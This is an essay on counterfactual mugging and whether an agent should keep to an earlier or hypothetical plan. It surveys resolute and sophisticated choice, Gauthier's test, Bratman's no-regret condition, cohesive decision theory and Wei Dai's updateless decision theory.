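A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* argues that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y should do X when Y arises. Another asks whether this is true because of how humans form habits, or only by definition, since someone who doesn't do X in Y isn't that sort of person. If paying strengthens a useful habit, it has a benefit that counts under CDT. If the claim is true by definition, an agent who refuses on tails shows that she was never the sort of person who pays. Not being that sort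 of person would have cost her $10,000 on heads, but it costs her nothing on tails.

Other comments there suggest how much people's reactions depend on the social setting. One commenter replaces the $100 payment with killing fifteen people, and supposes that Omega would have provided a much greater benefit if the coin had landed heads. Someone objects that an agent who seemed to receive such an offer would more probably have gone insane. Another asks readers to imagine a world where Omega is familiar and always keeps its promises. One commenter feels much less uncomfortable after picturing a world full of people who face similar dilemmas, and concludes that a constraint that had seemed purely ethical was partly social. This is only one person's report, but it suggests that we should be careful with intuitions about paying if they grow stronger when we imagine that everyone else pays too.

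An agent who has promised to pay and hates breaking her word has an ordinary reason to pay, because her conscience changes the payoffs as a penalty would. She might have adopted the goal of keeping her word because it was profitable, just as someone might take up running for her health and come to enjoy it. Once the goal is her own, she can act on it without asking whether her earlier self had any authority to give it to her.

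But Nesov's agent has promised nothing, so she could care deeply about keeping her promises and still refuse to pay. A goal that gave her a reason to pay would have to be stranger, such as honouring every bet she would have accepted if someone had offered it.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and another LessWrong user, cousin_it, independently devised a case that seems to show even a selfish agent should consider the outcome of the coin toss that didn't occur. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin and tells the agent how it fell. It asks her for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin fallen the other way.

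| What she would do | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

The agent on heads and the agent on tails are in a situation like the prisoner's dilemma. Each is $100 better off refusing, whatever the other would do, but both are better off if both pay than if both refuse. Someone who always pays ends up $9,900 richer than someone who always refuses, however the coin lands. In counterfactual mugging, refusers can reply that they end up richer on tails. They can't say that here, where payers do better whether we compare them before or after the toss.

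Leong concludes that we should evaluate policies rather than individual acts. An agent who considers only what is consistent with how the coin landed will refuse to pay whichever way it lands, and get nothing. He thinks that once we evaluate policies, it is natural to pay in counterfactual mugging as well.

A simpler reason to pay is that the agent would probably reason the same way on heads as on tails, so if she pays now, she would probably also have paid had the coin landed the other way. If so, Omega has predicted it, and she will receive $10,000 in the actual world. She needn't care about any other branch or give any weight to the possibility that the coin fell differently. She knows how the coin fell but not yet what Omega predicted, and her choice is evidence about the prediction. An EDT agent can therefore pay here for the same reason that she takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

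This argument doesn't show that the agent should pay in counterfactual mugging, where Omega gives her nothing on tails however closely her choices are correlated. As Leong accepts, paying in his case doesn't commit her to paying in the mugging. But he thinks the correlation can be removed. If Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails, the agent faces a different decision on each side. Even if she decides consistently, her willingness to pay $100 doesn't guarantee that she would pay $200. Leong suspects that she would then have to consider her policy as a whole.

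Different prices weaken the correlation, but probably not by enough to make refusing the better choice. Most people who would pay $200 for a prize of $10,000 would also pay $100. Under EDT, paying the $200 is worthwhile if it raises the probability that she would have paid on the other side by more than two percentage points. On heads, where she pays $100, the threshold is one point.

Suppose, then, that her choices on the two sides are completely independent. Whichever way the coin falls, if she pays, she loses $100, and the only benefit goes to the person she would have been had it fallen the other way. Leong's case has become two counterfactual muggings, one on each side of the coin. Someone who pays on both sides still does better than someone who refuses on both. But if she sees heads, she can't choose what she would have done on tails, and if she would have refused there, paying leaves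 her $100 poorer. People who already think she should choose acts by the policies they belong to will tell her to pay, and people who don't will tell her to refuse, as they would have in the original mugging.

A side bet can also produce a guaranteed gain in the original mugging. If an agent knows about the game in advance and is certain to pay, she can bet $5,050 on tails at even odds. On heads she receives $10,000 and loses the bet, and on tails she wins the bet and pays Omega $100, so she makes $4,950 either way. This might persuade her earlier self, who can still place the bet. But once the coin lands tails, she will collect her $5,050 whether or not she pays Omega. Nesov's agent also hears of the game too late to bet.

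### A case with only deference left

We can remove all these reasons from the mugging at once. Omega predicts the agent's choice by deduction from a brain scan, without creating anyone who hears the request. The agent is certain that she is real and that the coin fell tails. She wants money only for herself and doesn't care what would have happened on heads. She will never play such a game again. Nobody will find out what she did, she will not remember the meeting, and it will not change her habits. She has made no promise, faces no penalty and would feel no guilt. Omega would have paid her only on heads, so her choice is not evidence that she will receive any money.

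Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* already rules out other worlds and future meetings as reasons to pay. The further conditions rule out simulations and any goal that would make her glad to pay, so handing over the $100 will leave her poorer and improve nothing she cares about. She can still say that paying was the better policy before the toss, and that she would have chosen it then if asked. But this is a reason to pay now only if that earlier standpoint has some authority over her.

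## What theories of planning say about keeping to an earlier plan

Ruth can appeal to an earlier standpoint more easily than Nesov's agent can, because she actually had one. She knew about the game the day before the toss and resolved to pay on tails. The coin has now landed tails, she has no commitment device, and she wants only money. Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether a resolution like hers gives an agent a reason to act on it. They mostly had dieters, savers and negotiators in mind, and their theories agree more about those cases than about Ruth's.

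### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A student has an exam on Saturday morning and an invitation to a party on Friday night. At eight o'clock she can go to the party or stay at home. If she goes, she chooses at ten whether to leave or to stay until two. On Friday afternoon she values the three possible evenings like this:

- Going and leaving at ten is worth 10.
- Staying at home is worth 6.
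- Going and staying until two is worth 2.

She knows that at ten she will be enjoying herself and will want to stay, and that on Saturday she will wish she had left.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best and doesn't ask whether she will carry it out. She goes to the party meaning to leave at ten, reconsiders at ten, and stays until two. A sophisticated chooser predicts what her later selves will choose and picks the best plan they will carry out. She sees that she would stay until two, which makes going worth only 2, so she stays home. A resolute chooser adopts the plan she judges best and keeps to it for that reason, even though she would choose differently if she decided afresh. She goes, leaves at ten, and has the evening worth 10.

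If Ruth is naive, she resolves to pay, reconsiders when the coin lands tails, and refuses. Omega foresees this, so she would have received nothing on heads. If she is sophisticated, she also foresees that she would refuse, so she doesn't consider paying an available plan. Without a commitment device, naive and sophisticated agents therefore end up with the same amount of money. If a shopkeeper offers a device, the sophisticated agent will pay up to $4,950 for it, but the naive agent will turn it down because she believes her resolution is enough. If Ruth is resolute, she pays the $100 on tails and would have received $10,000 on heads.

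The student who leaves at ten has a better evening than the one who stays at home, and on Saturday she is glad she left. Ruth can't look forward to a similar benefit from paying, because once the coin has landed tails, she will never have more money as a result.

In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses Dynamic Consistency, the principle that an agent could rationally settle on a plan in advance if and only if she could rationally carry out each of its steps. He says one might expect this to hold when her basic desires stay the same, she revises her beliefs correctly on new evidence, and she knows that she will choose rationally. The student fails the condition about desires. Ruth can meet all three conditions, yet under CDT she could rationally settle on paying but could not rationally pay, because the plan, if she is sure to follow it, affects Omega's prediction, while the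 payment only reduces her money.

### McClennen's case for resoluteness

McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He rejects separability, the principle that an agent partway through a decision tree should rank her remaining options exactly as she would if they were a new problem with no history. He keeps the requirement that a plan she rightly judged acceptable at the outset should still be acceptable as she carries it out.

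Taken on its own, the part of Ruth's decision tree after tails is a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing. Under separability, she must prefer to lose nothing. Without separability, she may prefer to pay because she reached this point while following a plan that includes paying.

Dropping separability allows Ruth to give weight to her plan, but McClennen still has to explain why she should. According to Andreou's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007, revised 2025), McClennen and Gauthier both answer that being rational means following whichever way of deliberating best serves one's concerns. Someone who always picks the act that looks best at the time does worse in some situations than someone who can keep to a plan, so always picking that act is not the best way to deliberate.

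This is meant to give the later self a reason and not just a habit. Someone who pays from habit would also carry out a foolish plan. A resolute agent can check that she had good reasons for adopting her plan and that nothing has happened that the plan failed to allow for. Ruth's resolution passes both checks. But she must still decide whether a way of deliberating serves her concerns if it was worth $4,950 to her yesterday but will cost her $100 today.

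McClennen also defends resoluteness with an argument that seems to avoid this choice between standpoints. Adrian Piper explains in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* that McClennen wants the agent to be able to defend her plan both when she makes it and when she acts on it. Planning saves scarce resources that she values at both times. Piper finds two situations in which this justifies keeping to a plan: when the earlier and later selves both see a disadvantage in breaking it, and when both prefer keeping it to the drawbacks of being in conflict with themselves.

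The student may be in either situation at ten o'clock. If she can't trust herself to leave parties, she will have to miss many of them, and she may care about this even while she wants to stay. Ruth is in neither situation if the coin lands tails. Under Nesov's conditions, she loses nothing by breaking her resolution, and she has no future games in which she will need to trust herself. Piper thinks resolute choice can be justified even when it doesn't benefit both selves, as something closer to a law of reason in Kant's sense. McClennen resists this because he wants resoluteness to rest on practical advantage. If it does, Ruth has that advantage before the toss but no longer has it after the coin lands tails.

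McClennen has also looked for a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. The philosopher Michael Bratman (2017) objects in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that the earlier self will be gone when the later one acts, so it can't respond if the later one breaks the bargain. In the mugging, it is also hard to say what the later self gets in return. Her earlier self gave her a chance at $10,000, but that chance is gone by the time Omega asks for the $100.

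Ruth also isn't the kind of agent McClennen mainly had in mind. In *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, he describes resolute choice as the solution to "a very specific problem", that of an agent who doesn't evaluate prospects by their expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An agent who maximises expected utility ordinarily has no need to be resolute. Ruth maximises expected money, and she faces the question of whether to be resolute only because Omega rewards her on heads for what she would do on tails.

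### Wise choice

In the 1990s, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed a middle position he called wise choice. He thinks sophisticated and resolute choosers each make an unnecessary assumption. The sophisticated chooser assumes separability, so she predicts that her later self will choose as if she had never made a plan. The resolute chooser assumes that picking a plan at the start of a decision tree is equivalent to making all its choices at once, so she doesn't ask whether her later self will cooperate.

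A wise chooser predicts what she will do, as a sophisticated chooser does, but she allows that adopting a plan may change what she later prefers. The student considers whether deciding to leave at ten will make her want to leave then. She goes to the party if it will, and stays at home if she knows that she always abandons her resolutions by the second drink.

Ruth should likewise ask whether resolving to pay will make her prefer paying on tails. If so, she can adopt the plan and pay without acting against her preferences. Otherwise, she needs a commitment device. This seems a sensible way to choose plans, but it leaves open whether she ought to let her resolution change her preferences. A wise chooser who adopts the plan and then finds on tails that she still wants to keep the $100 has mispredicted her own preferences, and nothing in the theory obliges her to pay.

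### Risks already borne

In a 1989 article, the economist Mark Machina gave a different reason to reject separability. He described a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either child outright. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin reminds his mother that she said she preferred tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. Machina expects her to answer that Benjamin has had his chance.

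To see why her answer makes sense, let p be Abigail's chance of getting the treat, and suppose the mother values an arrangement at

1 + 4p(1 − p).

A fair toss is then worth 2 to her, and giving the treat to either child without a toss is worth 1. If she treats the situation after the toss as a new problem, giving the treat to Abigail is worth 1 and another toss is worth 2, so she tosses again. She will reason the same way after every toss, so nobody will ever get the treat.

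If she takes into account the toss she has already made, giving Abigail the treat completes an arrangement worth 2. Tossing again whenever Abigail wins the first toss would have given Abigail only a one-in-four chance, and that arrangement is worth 1.75. So she gives Abigail the treat. Machina's point is that a risk can still matter after it is over, so the risk of losing that Benjamin bore affects what his mother should do now that he has lost.

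Many defenders of expected utility accept the mother's choice but explain it differently. They distinguish between Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss and Abigail getting it through favouritism. If the mother values these outcomes differently, she can maximise expected utility and still refuse to toss again.

Ruth might try to reason like the mother. She had her chance at $10,000, so perhaps she should now accept the result and pay. But the mother cares about fairness, and Ruth cares only about money. Let H be the amount Omega would have given Ruth on heads. If she counts the heads side at its original weight, as Machina suggests, her two options are worth

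paying: 0.5 × H − 0.5 × 100

refusing: 0.5 × H.

Paying leaves her $50 worse off whatever H is. Remembering that she took a gamble and lost need not give her a reason to lose more. Paying comes out ahead only if H is $10,000 when she pays and $0 when she refuses, and to claim this she must treat her present choice as settling what Omega would have done. Machina's argument doesn't support that claim. If Benjamin had won the toss, he would have had the treat, and nothing his mother now does for Abigail can change that.

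An agent who dislikes leaving a fair bet unsettled could use Machina's reasoning to justify paying Omega, but Ruth has no such dislike.

### Gauthier's test

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, argues for keeping to plans without relying on a taste for fairness. He imagines that his crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. The neighbour, who is a good judge of sincerity, will help first only if he expects help in return. But Gauthier is about to retire to Florida, so once his own crops are in, helping the neighbour will take effort and bring him no benefit. If he always does what is best for him from the moment of choice onward, he can't sincerely promise to help, and he will have to harvest alone.

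The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by how well the agent's life goes when she uses it, including the opportunities it gives her. Someone who can sincerely give assurances and then honour them will get help with her harvest, so on this view honouring them is rational.

He doesn't think people should keep every commitment. A man who promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, should break the promise if his absence will cause only minor inconvenience. But a buyer who offers $100 for something she could have bought for $50 should still pay the $100, provided she values it at $100 or more. If she felt free to go back on any offer that turned out not to be the best she could have made, nobody who knew this would sell to her.

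In the test Gauthier draws from these cases, the agent compares how well she expects her life to go if she keeps her commitment with how well she thinks it would have gone if she had made none. She should keep it if the first is at least as good as the second. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is now best for her. The buyer's commitment passes the test because a deal at $100 is no worse for her than no deal. The commitment made by the man with the interview fails because he would have been better off promising nothing.

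The hitchhiker easily passes Gauthier's test, because keeping her commitment leaves her alive and $100 poorer, and she would have died if she had made none. Ruth fails it. She loses $100 by paying, and would have lost nothing on tails if she had never resolved to pay, so under this test she should keep her money.

Gauthier considers a case much like hers. In another version of the harvest, chance determines whether the exchange of help will benefit him. With a probability of 0.8 it is worth 8 to him, and otherwise it is worth 0. Harvesting alone is worth 5. Before he knows how things will turn out, exchanging help is worth

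0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4,

so it seems that he should give the assurance. But if he is unlucky, honouring it will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5 by promising nothing, and by his own test he should then break his word. The neighbour can work this out. Harvesting separately is worth 9 to the neighbour, and giving help is worth 10 if Gauthier always returns it but only 8 if he returns it when he is lucky. So the neighbour declines, and Gauthier gets 5 instead of 6.4.

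An agent who accepts the test suffers a similar loss in the mugging. Gauthier holds that she can't sincerely commit to an act if she believes performing it would leave her worse off than making no commitment. Ruth's resolution requires her to pay only on tails, when paying is always a loss. If she accepts the test, she can't sincerely resolve to pay, so Omega will give her nothing on heads. Without a commitment device, accepting the test costs her an expected $4,950.

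Gauthier had earlier defended a rule that would have avoided this result. Under it, an agent keeps her commitment if she can look back and confirm that making it was rational given what she knew then. Ruth can confirm this, so she would pay. He gave up the rule because it can require an agent to carry out a commitment that she now knows has made her worse off. She made it believing that it was the best thing to do, and he argues that carrying it out anyway would disregard what she has since learned.

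A supporter of paying will reply, as Demski does, that Ruth always knew the coin might land tails. Gauthier anticipates this reply. He allows that someone may have thought her threat was likely to fail, and may now be in exactly the situation she foresaw, but he still says she has discovered that she was wrong to think making the threat was best. That doesn't follow, since a bet can be good even if it loses. But Gauthier can restate his point without saying that the earlier self was mistaken. Ruth wants more money, and she now knows that her plan won't give her any.

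He has a better argument for treating the hitchhiker differently from Ruth. When a neighbour helps Gauthier with his harvest because Gauthier has assured him of help in return, the neighbour's request for that help is a sign that the assurance worked. The same is true of the hitchhiker when the driver asks to be paid. But when Omega asks Ruth for $100, she learns from the request that her plan has brought her nothing.

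### When a wider policy covers the loss

Gauthier's test can still support paying if the resolution belongs to a wider policy. He gives the example of a firm that retaliates whenever its competitors cut their prices. Retaliating may lose money on a particular occasion, but the firm should still do it if the policy has made it more profitable overall than it would have been without the policy.

Suppose Ruth adopted a policy of paying in every mugging, won $10,000 last year, and has now lost. If she pays, she will be $9,900 better off than if she had never adopted the policy, so paying passes the test. Paying also passes if she hasn't won yet but expects to play again, since one more game is worth $4,950 on average. She should then pay even if refusing today wouldn't affect her later games, because refusing is incompatible with the policy she adopted.

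If she plays only once, she might appeal to a broader policy, such as keeping every resolution that was a good bet when she made it. Over her life this has probably gained her far more than $100. But if her policy has always been to keep resolutions only when they have done her some good, she may refuse. Gauthier requires her to compare her actual policy with having none, not with the best policy she could have had. So two people who lost the same toss might have to act differently because of what they decided about other matters years before. That is a strange result for a theory of rational choice, though it would not surprise anyone who thinks that plans create reasons.

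The test also limits the losses an agent must accept for the sake of a policy. Gauthier considers an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the person who made it if she had to carry it out. Such a threat might be worth making if it were very unlikely to fail. But if it did fail, she would lose more by carrying it out than she had ever gained from her policy of making threats, so she should not carry it out. For the same reason, the agent in MacAskill's Bomb should pay $100 to take the safe box, since no policy can have benefited her enough to make up for burning to death. Gauthier can therefore explain why a large loss may justify abandoning a plan when a small one does not, which is difficult for someone who judges plans only by their expected value at the outset.

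McClennen and Gauthier both contrast the value of an act with the value of a way of deliberating, and say that a good way of deliberating can lead to an act that looks bad by itself. Andreou thinks this contrast may be too simple. One can evaluate either as a whole or at a particular time, and if one evaluates both in the same way, the verdicts will not conflict.

This seems right in the mugging. Resolving to pay is good when judged as a whole from before the toss, and so is the payment, because it is part of what the resolution consists in. After tails, the payment costs $100, and so does being someone who is about to make it. People who call Ruth's resolution rational and her payment irrational are judging the resolution from Friday and the payment from Saturday. They may have good grounds for doing so, but their verdicts differ because they judge from different days, not because a resolution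 and a payment are different kinds of thing.

### Bratman and regret

Bratman observes that people decide in advance what to do, work out the details later, and stop considering options that would conflict with the plan. They could not organise their lives or cooperate if they reconsidered every decision whenever their preferences changed. He therefore holds that a rational planner is under some pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it.

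In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman uses the idea of regret to say when someone should keep to a plan they would now prefer to abandon. As Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman rejects both resolute and sophisticated choice. He thinks resolute choice leaves people unable to change plans when they come to rank their options differently, and sophisticated choice can't explain why they should sometimes keep to a plan despite a new ranking.

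Bratman proposes a no-regret condition. An agent should normally keep to her plan, whatever she now prefers, if when the plan is complete she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having given it up. The student will regret staying at the party, so she should leave at ten. Bratman allows exceptions because regret can be misguided.

The condition also works where preferences don't shift, as in a case the philosopher Warren Quinn devised. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings that passes an electric current through his body. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, too small a change for him to feel, and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down. Each increase looks worth taking, but if he takes them all, he will be rich and in agony. If he plans to stop at a low setting, he will later be glad he kept to the plan, so under Bratman's condition he should stop there.

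Ruth's plan is complete when she hands over the $100. If she refuses, that evening she will have $100 more than if she had paid, and she will have nothing to regret. If she pays, she will wish she had kept the money. So the condition gives her no reason to pay. Bratman reaches the same conclusion about Kavka's toxin, and Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about that case.

By the same reasoning, it seems the hitchhiker should not pay the driver. By the time she reaches town, she has already been rescued, and if she keeps her money, she will look back alive and $100 richer. She will be glad that she planned to pay when the driver looked at her, but she need not regret abandoning the plan afterwards. This makes Bratman's condition less attractive to anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay. A hitchhiker who accepts the condition, and cares only about her life and her money, will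 have trouble forming the intention to pay that would save her.

Bratman would say that Ruth's plan was flawed from the start. In his later essay, he writes that someone who plans rationally assumes that it will be rationally permissible to carry out each part of the plan when its time comes. If paying won't be permissible on tails, Ruth should not have resolved to pay. So she can't defend the payment by saying that her resolution was sound, because its soundness depends on whether paying is permissible.

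The essay also suggests a reason to admire Ruth more than Bea. Bratman distinguishes managing oneself over time from governing oneself. Ulysses at the mast manages himself, but he doesn't govern himself while the Sirens sing, because he can't act on his own judgement. Bea is like Ulysses if her device works by force. Ruth, who pays without a device, might seem to govern herself both before and after the toss.

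But Bratman holds that a person governs herself over time only if she also governs herself at each moment, which means acting on what she cares about at that moment. He thinks plans matter most when the agent's values don't settle the question. In an example he takes from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Neither choice is better, so if he decides to stay and later changes his mind, he acts on his own values each time. Still, he governs his life less well than if he had kept to his decision. Ruth's values do settle the question when the coin lands tails, because she cares only about money and refusing leaves her with more of it.

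The philosopher Edward Hinchman also thinks it matters how we will look back, but he focuses on a more specific kind of regret. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), he points out that keeping a commitment involves three perspectives: the self who forms the intention, the self who acts on it, and a later self who looks back on how the other two were related. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017), he argues that someone who forms an intention expects not to look back and wonder how she could have trusted that intention.

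This may support Ruth's payment slightly more than Bratman's condition does. After paying, she will be sorry to have lost $100, but she may not think she was foolish to trust herself, because her earlier self understood the game, calculated correctly and wanted what she wants. Yet she may also wonder why she let an intention guide her after learning that it could no longer benefit her. To see that the bet was good, she only had to trust her earlier self's judgement about the bet before the toss, not about what to do after losing.

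### Where the theories disagree

The table shows what each theory implies for an agent without a commitment device. In the hitchhiker case and the mugging, she cares only about her life and her money. The hitchhiker entry for Bratman's condition is based on the reasoning above.

| Theory | Temptation (the party) | Parfit's hitchhiker, once in town | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
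| Naive choice | Plans to leave at ten, but stays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Sophisticated choice | Stays at home | Refuses | Refuses |
| Resolute choice | Leaves at ten | Pays | Pays |
| Wise choice | Leaves at ten if planning to has made her want to; otherwise stays at home | Pays if planning to has made her want to | Pays if planning to has made her want to |
| Gauthier's test | Leaves at ten | Pays | Refuses, unless a wider policy makes up for the loss |
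| Bratman's no-regret condition | Leaves at ten | Refuses | Refuses |

Gauthier and Bratman both think a plan can give someone a reason to act against her present preferences, but neither thinks Ruth's plan by itself gives her a reason to pay. So someone can take plans seriously and still refuse Omega. Refusing doesn't make her fickle or weak-willed, since she can still leave the party at ten and, if she follows Gauthier, pay the driver.

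When an agent should keep to her plan according to these theories, she gets something for doing so. The student does well in her exam, and the hitchhiker survives. But Ruth gets nothing for paying when the coin lands tails. Anyone who defends her payment as resolute choice must judge her plan by what it was worth when she made it and ignore how it turned out.

The cases where keeping to a plan looks most sensible may not depend on plans at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that Quinn's man should stop turning up the current, but no such agreement that anyone should drink Kavka's toxin. The entry also describes how the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman object to using plans to explain even cases of temptation. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second without missing her deadline,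 but if she keeps doing so, she will miss it. She has to stop in time to finish the memo, whether or not she planned when to stop.

If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, the student should leave the party early because she wants to pass her exam, and she would have the same reason to leave if she had gone without a plan. Ruth has no comparable goal that paying would serve. Without her resolution, the only consideration in favour of paying would be that it would have been good to resolve to pay.

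## Acting on a commitment that was never made

The only consideration in favor of paying, for Nesov's agent, is that she would have committed to it. Anyone who thinks she should pay has to explain why a commitment she never made should guide her now. Philosophers were already debating a related question before Nesov described his case in 2009. They asked whether a decision theory is at fault when people who follow it do badly because they lack a commitment device.

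### Eve without a device

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, say that it is not. Their main example is Satan's Apple, in which Eve takes every piece she is offered and loses Eden, ending nine units worse off than if she had refused them all. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. If Eve had stopped after ten pieces, she would have had all but about a thousandth of the apple and stayed in Eden.

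Planning to stop after a million pieces won't save Eve. She can still change her mind, and when Satan offers the next piece, she still does better to take it. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve, but since he can't affect what the others say, he should tell her to take piece 37. So on their view, each of Eve's choices is rational, even though together they ruin her. A later paper, *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, adds that a trader could exploit agents like Eve through a series of deals that together guarantee a loss, although their preferences have no obvious defect.

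One can say the same about someone who would refuse to pay Omega. She gets nothing if the coin lands heads, but that shows how much a commitment device is worth, not that refusing is a mistake. If anything, she is easier to defend than Eve, who has actually lost Eden. An agent who refuses on tails has lost nothing, since she would have missed out on Omega's prize only if the coin had landed heads.

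Eve also differs from Nesov's agent in that she knows exactly what is coming but can't bind herself. Nesov's agent might have been able to bind herself, but nobody told her about the game until she had lost it.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham generalises this defence into the Binding Principle, and the three philosophers confirmed to him that it was what they had in mind. According to the principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This would protect CDT and EDT from Demski's complaint that their followers want to bind themselves to one act and then choose another. If the principle is true, their wish for a commitment device shows only that such devices are useful.

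For Meacham, a decision problem consists of an agent's credences, her utilities and the acts open to her. A comprehensive strategy is a function that picks an act for every decision problem she might face. On his definition, an agent who can bind herself has, at every point in her life, an extra act for each comprehensive strategy, and performing that act leads directly to the outcome that following the strategy would have produced. She could have prepared for Omega as a child by choosing a strategy that covered every problem at once.

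Meacham distinguishes this power from great willpower, which he thinks wouldn't help. An agent who always follows CDT can't carry out a plan that CDT forbids, however determined she is.

He rejects the Binding Principle because adding binding acts to a problem makes it a different problem. He shows this with a case called Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in Aleppo or Damascus, and Death, an excellent predictor, has already written down where to meet him. Under CDT the man can't settle on either city, since any reason to think he will go to one is a reason to go to the other.

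Some defenders of CDT reply that the man trying to escape Death could let a coin decide. But this helps only if Death can't predict the coin, in which case the man's chance of surviving rises from almost none to even. CDT may give good advice in this much easier situation, but that doesn't show that its advice was good in the original one. Similarly, Meacham says that telling Eve she would be fine if she could bind herself amounts to telling her she would be fine in a different situation. Being omniscient would help her too, but that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

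He allows a weaker excuse, that it's unfair to blame a decision theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without a commitment device. But some rules let Eve stop after finitely many pieces without one, so the excuse doesn't apply to CDT.

His argument defeats the Binding Principle as a general rule, but it doesn't show that refusing Omega counts against CDT. Without the principle, a theory's counterintuitive results count against it. But someone who thinks the later self should keep her $100 doesn't find her refusal counterintuitive, so he doesn't need the principle to excuse it.

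### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's own example of a rule that keeps Eve in Eden is cohesive decision theory. It gives each comprehensive strategy the value

Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w).

- CS is the proposition that the agent acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy.
- w is one complete way that things might turn out, and the sum covers all of them.
- ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in w, supposing that CS is true. In the evidential version, this is her credence in w conditional on CS. In the causal version, it is her credence that w would come about if CS were true.
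- iu(w) is the utility she initially assigned to w.

On Meacham's theory, an agent should find the strategy with the highest value and do what it specifies for the decision she now faces. He describes these acts as the ones she would have bound herself to if she had been able. Unlike McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman, he doesn't require her to have made a plan, so his theory applies directly to Nesov's agent.

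Meacham doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but his formula is easy to apply to it. If the agent was initially certain that she would play, the strategy of paying beats refusing by the usual $4,950. More realistically, her initial credence that she would ever play was some tiny number g, and the strategy of paying is better by $4,950g, which is positive however small g is. So she should pay even if she had never thought about the game. The causal version gives this answer only if supposing that she follows a strategy changes what Omega predicts. That makes sense if we imagine her adopting the strategy before Omega had any evidence about her.

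Meacham argues, much as Demski does about the sandwiches, that she isn't ignoring what she has learned, because her evidence still affects what she does. A decision problem includes her current credences, so when she learns that the coin fell tails, she knows she is in the situation where her strategy requires her to pay. Learning this doesn't reduce the weight that heads had when she compared strategies.

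Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He replies that the question is hard to state fairly. If "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends, the question assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means what cohesive decision theory recommends, an agent who follows that theory is already acting reasonably by her current credences.

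This reply protects cohesive decision theory from a quick refutation, but any consistent theory could use it. Meacham accepts that the theory needs positive support, and he thinks it gets that support by giving the intuitively correct advice in particular cases.

Eve's case supports acting on a commitment that was never made. She never committed to anything, but if she acts throughout as though she had committed to stopping after ten pieces, she keeps Eden and nearly all of the apple, which is everything the commitment would have brought her. Nesov's agent gets no such benefit by acting as though she had committed to paying, because Omega would have rewarded her only on heads. The intuition that Eve should stop is therefore no reason to think that the agent should pay.

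Meacham also mentions a case in which his theory looks worse than the standard one. An alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she doubts that she will stay sober.

A second version of the theory avoids relying on what she used to value. Let cr be her current credences, u her current utilities, and ic₁, ic₂ and so on the initial credences she thinks she might have had. A strategy's value is then

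Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) · u(wⱼ).

This formula depends only on the agent's present state of mind, so someone who accepts the time-slice view could use it without granting her past self any authority. But she would still need a reason to judge strategies by credences she now knows are out of date.

### The updateless formula

Wei Dai reached a very similar theory by another route, while thinking about how to design an artificial intelligence. He asks what output a decision algorithm should return when its input is all its memories and sensory data. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, his post *Towards a New Decision Theory* dates from August 2009, five months after Nesov's, and doesn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory".

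Dai represents each way the world might be as a computer program that may run the algorithm somewhere inside it. The algorithm works out how all these programs would run if it returned a given output, and picks the output with the best expected result. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of returning output Y on input X as

Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

E is a list of complete histories, one for each program, and U(E) is the utility of those histories. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have those histories if the algorithm answered X with Y. The algorithm has to estimate these probabilities because it usually can't work out everything that follows from its answer.

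When Dai applies this to counterfactual mugging, paying is again the better choice, because the algorithm never sets the probability of heads to zero. It can ignore a program only if the algorithm's output would make no difference in that program, and what happens if the coin lands heads depends on what the algorithm outputs if it lands tails.

The same method gives the usual answers to ordinary probability questions. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red and five white balls, and the algorithm must state the probability that each ball drawn will be red. It scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that appears. The answers with the highest expected score before any draw are one half for the first ball and, if that ball is red, four ninths for the second. Someone who revised her probabilities after each draw would give the same answers.

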